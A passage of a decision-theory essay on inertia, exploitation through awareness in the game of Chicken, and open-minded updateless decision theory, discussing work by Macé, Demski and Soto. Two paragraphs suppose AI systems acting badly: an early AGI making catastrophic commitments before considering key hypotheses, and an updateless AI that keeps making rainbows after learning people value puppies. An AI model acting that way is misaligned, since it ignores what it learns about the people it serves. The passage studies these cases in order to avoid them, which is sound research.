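One reason for inertia is that the status quo may contain information. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, give the example of an employee who knows little about pensions and keeps the default contribution. This might be wise if whoever designed the form made the most common choice the default. But Alice chose her policy before she had thought of crazy opponents, so it contains no information about how common they are.

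Another reason is that inertia can explain why people stick with what they have without supposing that their tastes change whenever their possessions do. *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler 2004) contrasts explanations based on changing preferences with one based on incomplete preferences. The latter fits Alice, whose dislike of crashing hasn't changed. But it only explains why she might keep daring, and she wants to know whether she should keep daring.

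Inertia also makes Alice's choice depend on when she thought of the crazy opponent. Suppose her twin has the same interval for p but thought of this opponent before making any commitment, and used maximin to choose swerving. If both now follow inertia, Alice will dare and her twin will swerve, although they have the same credences and face the same payoffs. Elga's complaint about Sally's two situations applies too. Alice can reply that updateless agents already let an earlier perspective guide their choices, but her earlier perspective was less informed.

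People who apply inertia to one step at a time can miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose the doctor has $20 and can swap it for her bet on a parasite, then swap the bet for $21. She won't make the first swap, because the bet isn't better than $20 under every one of her probability functions. If she applies inertia to whole policies instead, she will make both swaps, because ending with $21 is better than keeping $20 under every function.

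Planning a whole policy can be a lot of work. Bewley (1987), in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, shows that a person can sometimes avoid this and still achieve a maximal plan by doing a finite calculation in each period. The calculation ignores the distant future and may ignore unlikely contingencies. This shortcut is risky for Alice because her opponent reacts to what she would do in situations that may never arise.

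### Exploitation through awareness

The best argument for inertia in this game is that the opponent can foresee how Alice will choose. Suppose a normal predictor knows that she will think of the crazy type if he dares. If she would choose by maximin, he can expect her to swerve, so he dares even though he isn't crazy. If she would follow inertia, he can expect her to dare, so he swerves and she never thinks of the crazy type.

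| How Alice chooses once she is aware | Her policy | Score against a normal opponent | Score against a crazy opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Dare | 0 | −10 |
| Maximin or minimax regret | Swerve | −1 | −1 |

She could also toss a coin when the time comes, since maximality permits both policies. But if the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land and decides to dare, she will crash half the time. Her expected score would then be −5.5, lower than she would get against him by settling on either policy. When others act on predictions of her behaviour, she therefore has a reason to decide in advance how to handle incomparable options.

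Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making her aware of something, and her new best policy then does worse against that adversary than her previous best policy. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by her revised prior. For example, if p is exactly 0.3, swerving is worth −1 and daring −3, but only daring protects her from normal predictors.

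They consider an agent who is open-minded unless this would make her exploitable, in which case she returns to the policies she accepted before her discovery. They think this gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses the revised prior, she should accept that normal predictors will sometimes take advantage of her, because the crashes she avoids matter more.

One might object that opponents now have an incentive to act crazy to influence Alice's prior. A defender can answer that Alice would have chosen to swerve anyway if she had known about crazy opponents from the start, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. This answer is good when p is 0.3, but weaker when her interval is 0.02 to 0.4, because a fully aware Alice could then have chosen either policy.

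The interval also reduces the conflict, because maximality permits daring, which is also unexploitable. She could use unexploitability to choose among the policies that maximality permits, but she could just as well use the worst case, which favours swerving.

Inertia protects her only when the possible loss is moderate or the new hypothesis may be very unlikely. If a crash were worth −100, she should swerve whenever p was above 0.01. Her whole interval is above 0.01, so she would swerve even with inertia, and normal predictors could exploit her.

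Alice might want to make herself closed-minded to prevent this. Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to do so only for one of three reasons: open-mindedness takes more computation, it might lead her to beliefs or preferences she doesn't now endorse, or others would respond better to a closed-minded agent. The second reason conflicts with Steele and Stefánsson's principle, described in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), that rational agents should not expect greater awareness to change how they rank their options. The third reason matters most in Chicken.

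Macé and colleagues wrote about this problem because they want to prevent AI systems from making catastrophic commitments. In games like Chicken, each side can gain by committing first. They worry that this could push early artificial general intelligence (AGI) to commit before it has thought of important hypotheses, such as the ideas of fairness that others may hold. They hope the research will eventually lead to concrete advice for the people overseeing such systems.

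### Learning which prior to use

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024; UDT is updateless decision theory) argues that even an agent who is aware of everything relevant may need to revise her prior. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what world she is in, but a broad prior includes many strange possibilities. Suppose you start with a 0.5 probability of ending up in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to re-evaluate after every observation, and you then find yourself on Earth. If you are strictly updateless, you still give the lizards' rewards a weight of 0.5, and you may act to please them for the rest of your life.

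Demski suggests that agents could eventually update on each observation, perhaps after a long delay. One could object that an agent has nothing better to rely on than its own prior. Demski replies that people are still working out which prior they endorse. If designers had narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and their AI could find out which was right, they would want it to do so and act on the answer.

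In an example from Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), an AI will soon learn whether people value puppies or rainbows, and it starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Suppose people care as much about what the AI would have made if they had valued the other thing as about what it actually makes.

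| The AI's policy | Value if people value puppies | Value if people value rainbows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless AI with this prior would make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Demski proposes choosing a policy as if the two hypotheses were bargaining, with each guaranteed at least what it would get from an AI that updates. Demski also mentions that imprecise probabilities might justify departing from the highest expected value, but doesn't develop the idea. The idea works in this example. If the probability that people value puppies ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest expected value is 93 for making what people value, 60 for always making rainbows and 54 for always making puppies. Maximin therefore selects making what people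 value, which requires the AI to use what it learns.

The bargaining proposal gives Alice less helpful advice. After seeing the opponent dare, an agent who updated would swerve and score −1 against either type. Daring would lower the score against a crazy opponent to −10, so a bargain between the two hypotheses would exclude daring however small p was. Alice would have to swerve even if only one opponent in a million were crazy, and every normal predictor could exploit her.

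It is also unclear whether updateless agents would choose to stay as they are. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that they would. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched basic results of this kind for agents who maximise expected utility, including several updateless ones.

In a comment on Demski's 2024 essay, Martín Soto doubts that there is a general solution. He argues that if you let new information change your choices, others may be able to exploit that, but if you don't, you are stuck with your old beliefs. Updating only on which prior you endorse isn't safe either, because someone could punish you for that too. He recommends studying which kinds of learning are safe in the actual world.

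Demski replies that people who face the same choice repeatedly can get some of both benefits. Suppose you have $500, a coin has landed tails, and a perfect predictor asks you for $100 five times. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000 for each time you would have paid after tails. A strictly updateless agent who values every dollar equally pays every time, while one who updates never pays. If you instead maximise the product of your final wealth after heads and after tails, you pay twice, because $20,500 × $300 is slightly more than the $30,500 × $200 you would get by paying three times. Soto answers that each decision still involves the same trade-off. Alice can't spread her choices like this if she plays only once.

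In *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto adds that every prior covers only some possibilities, and too few for anyone to know enough to commit to something forever. This is also true of Alice's revised prior, which now includes crazy opponents but still leaves out any kind she hasn't thought of yet.
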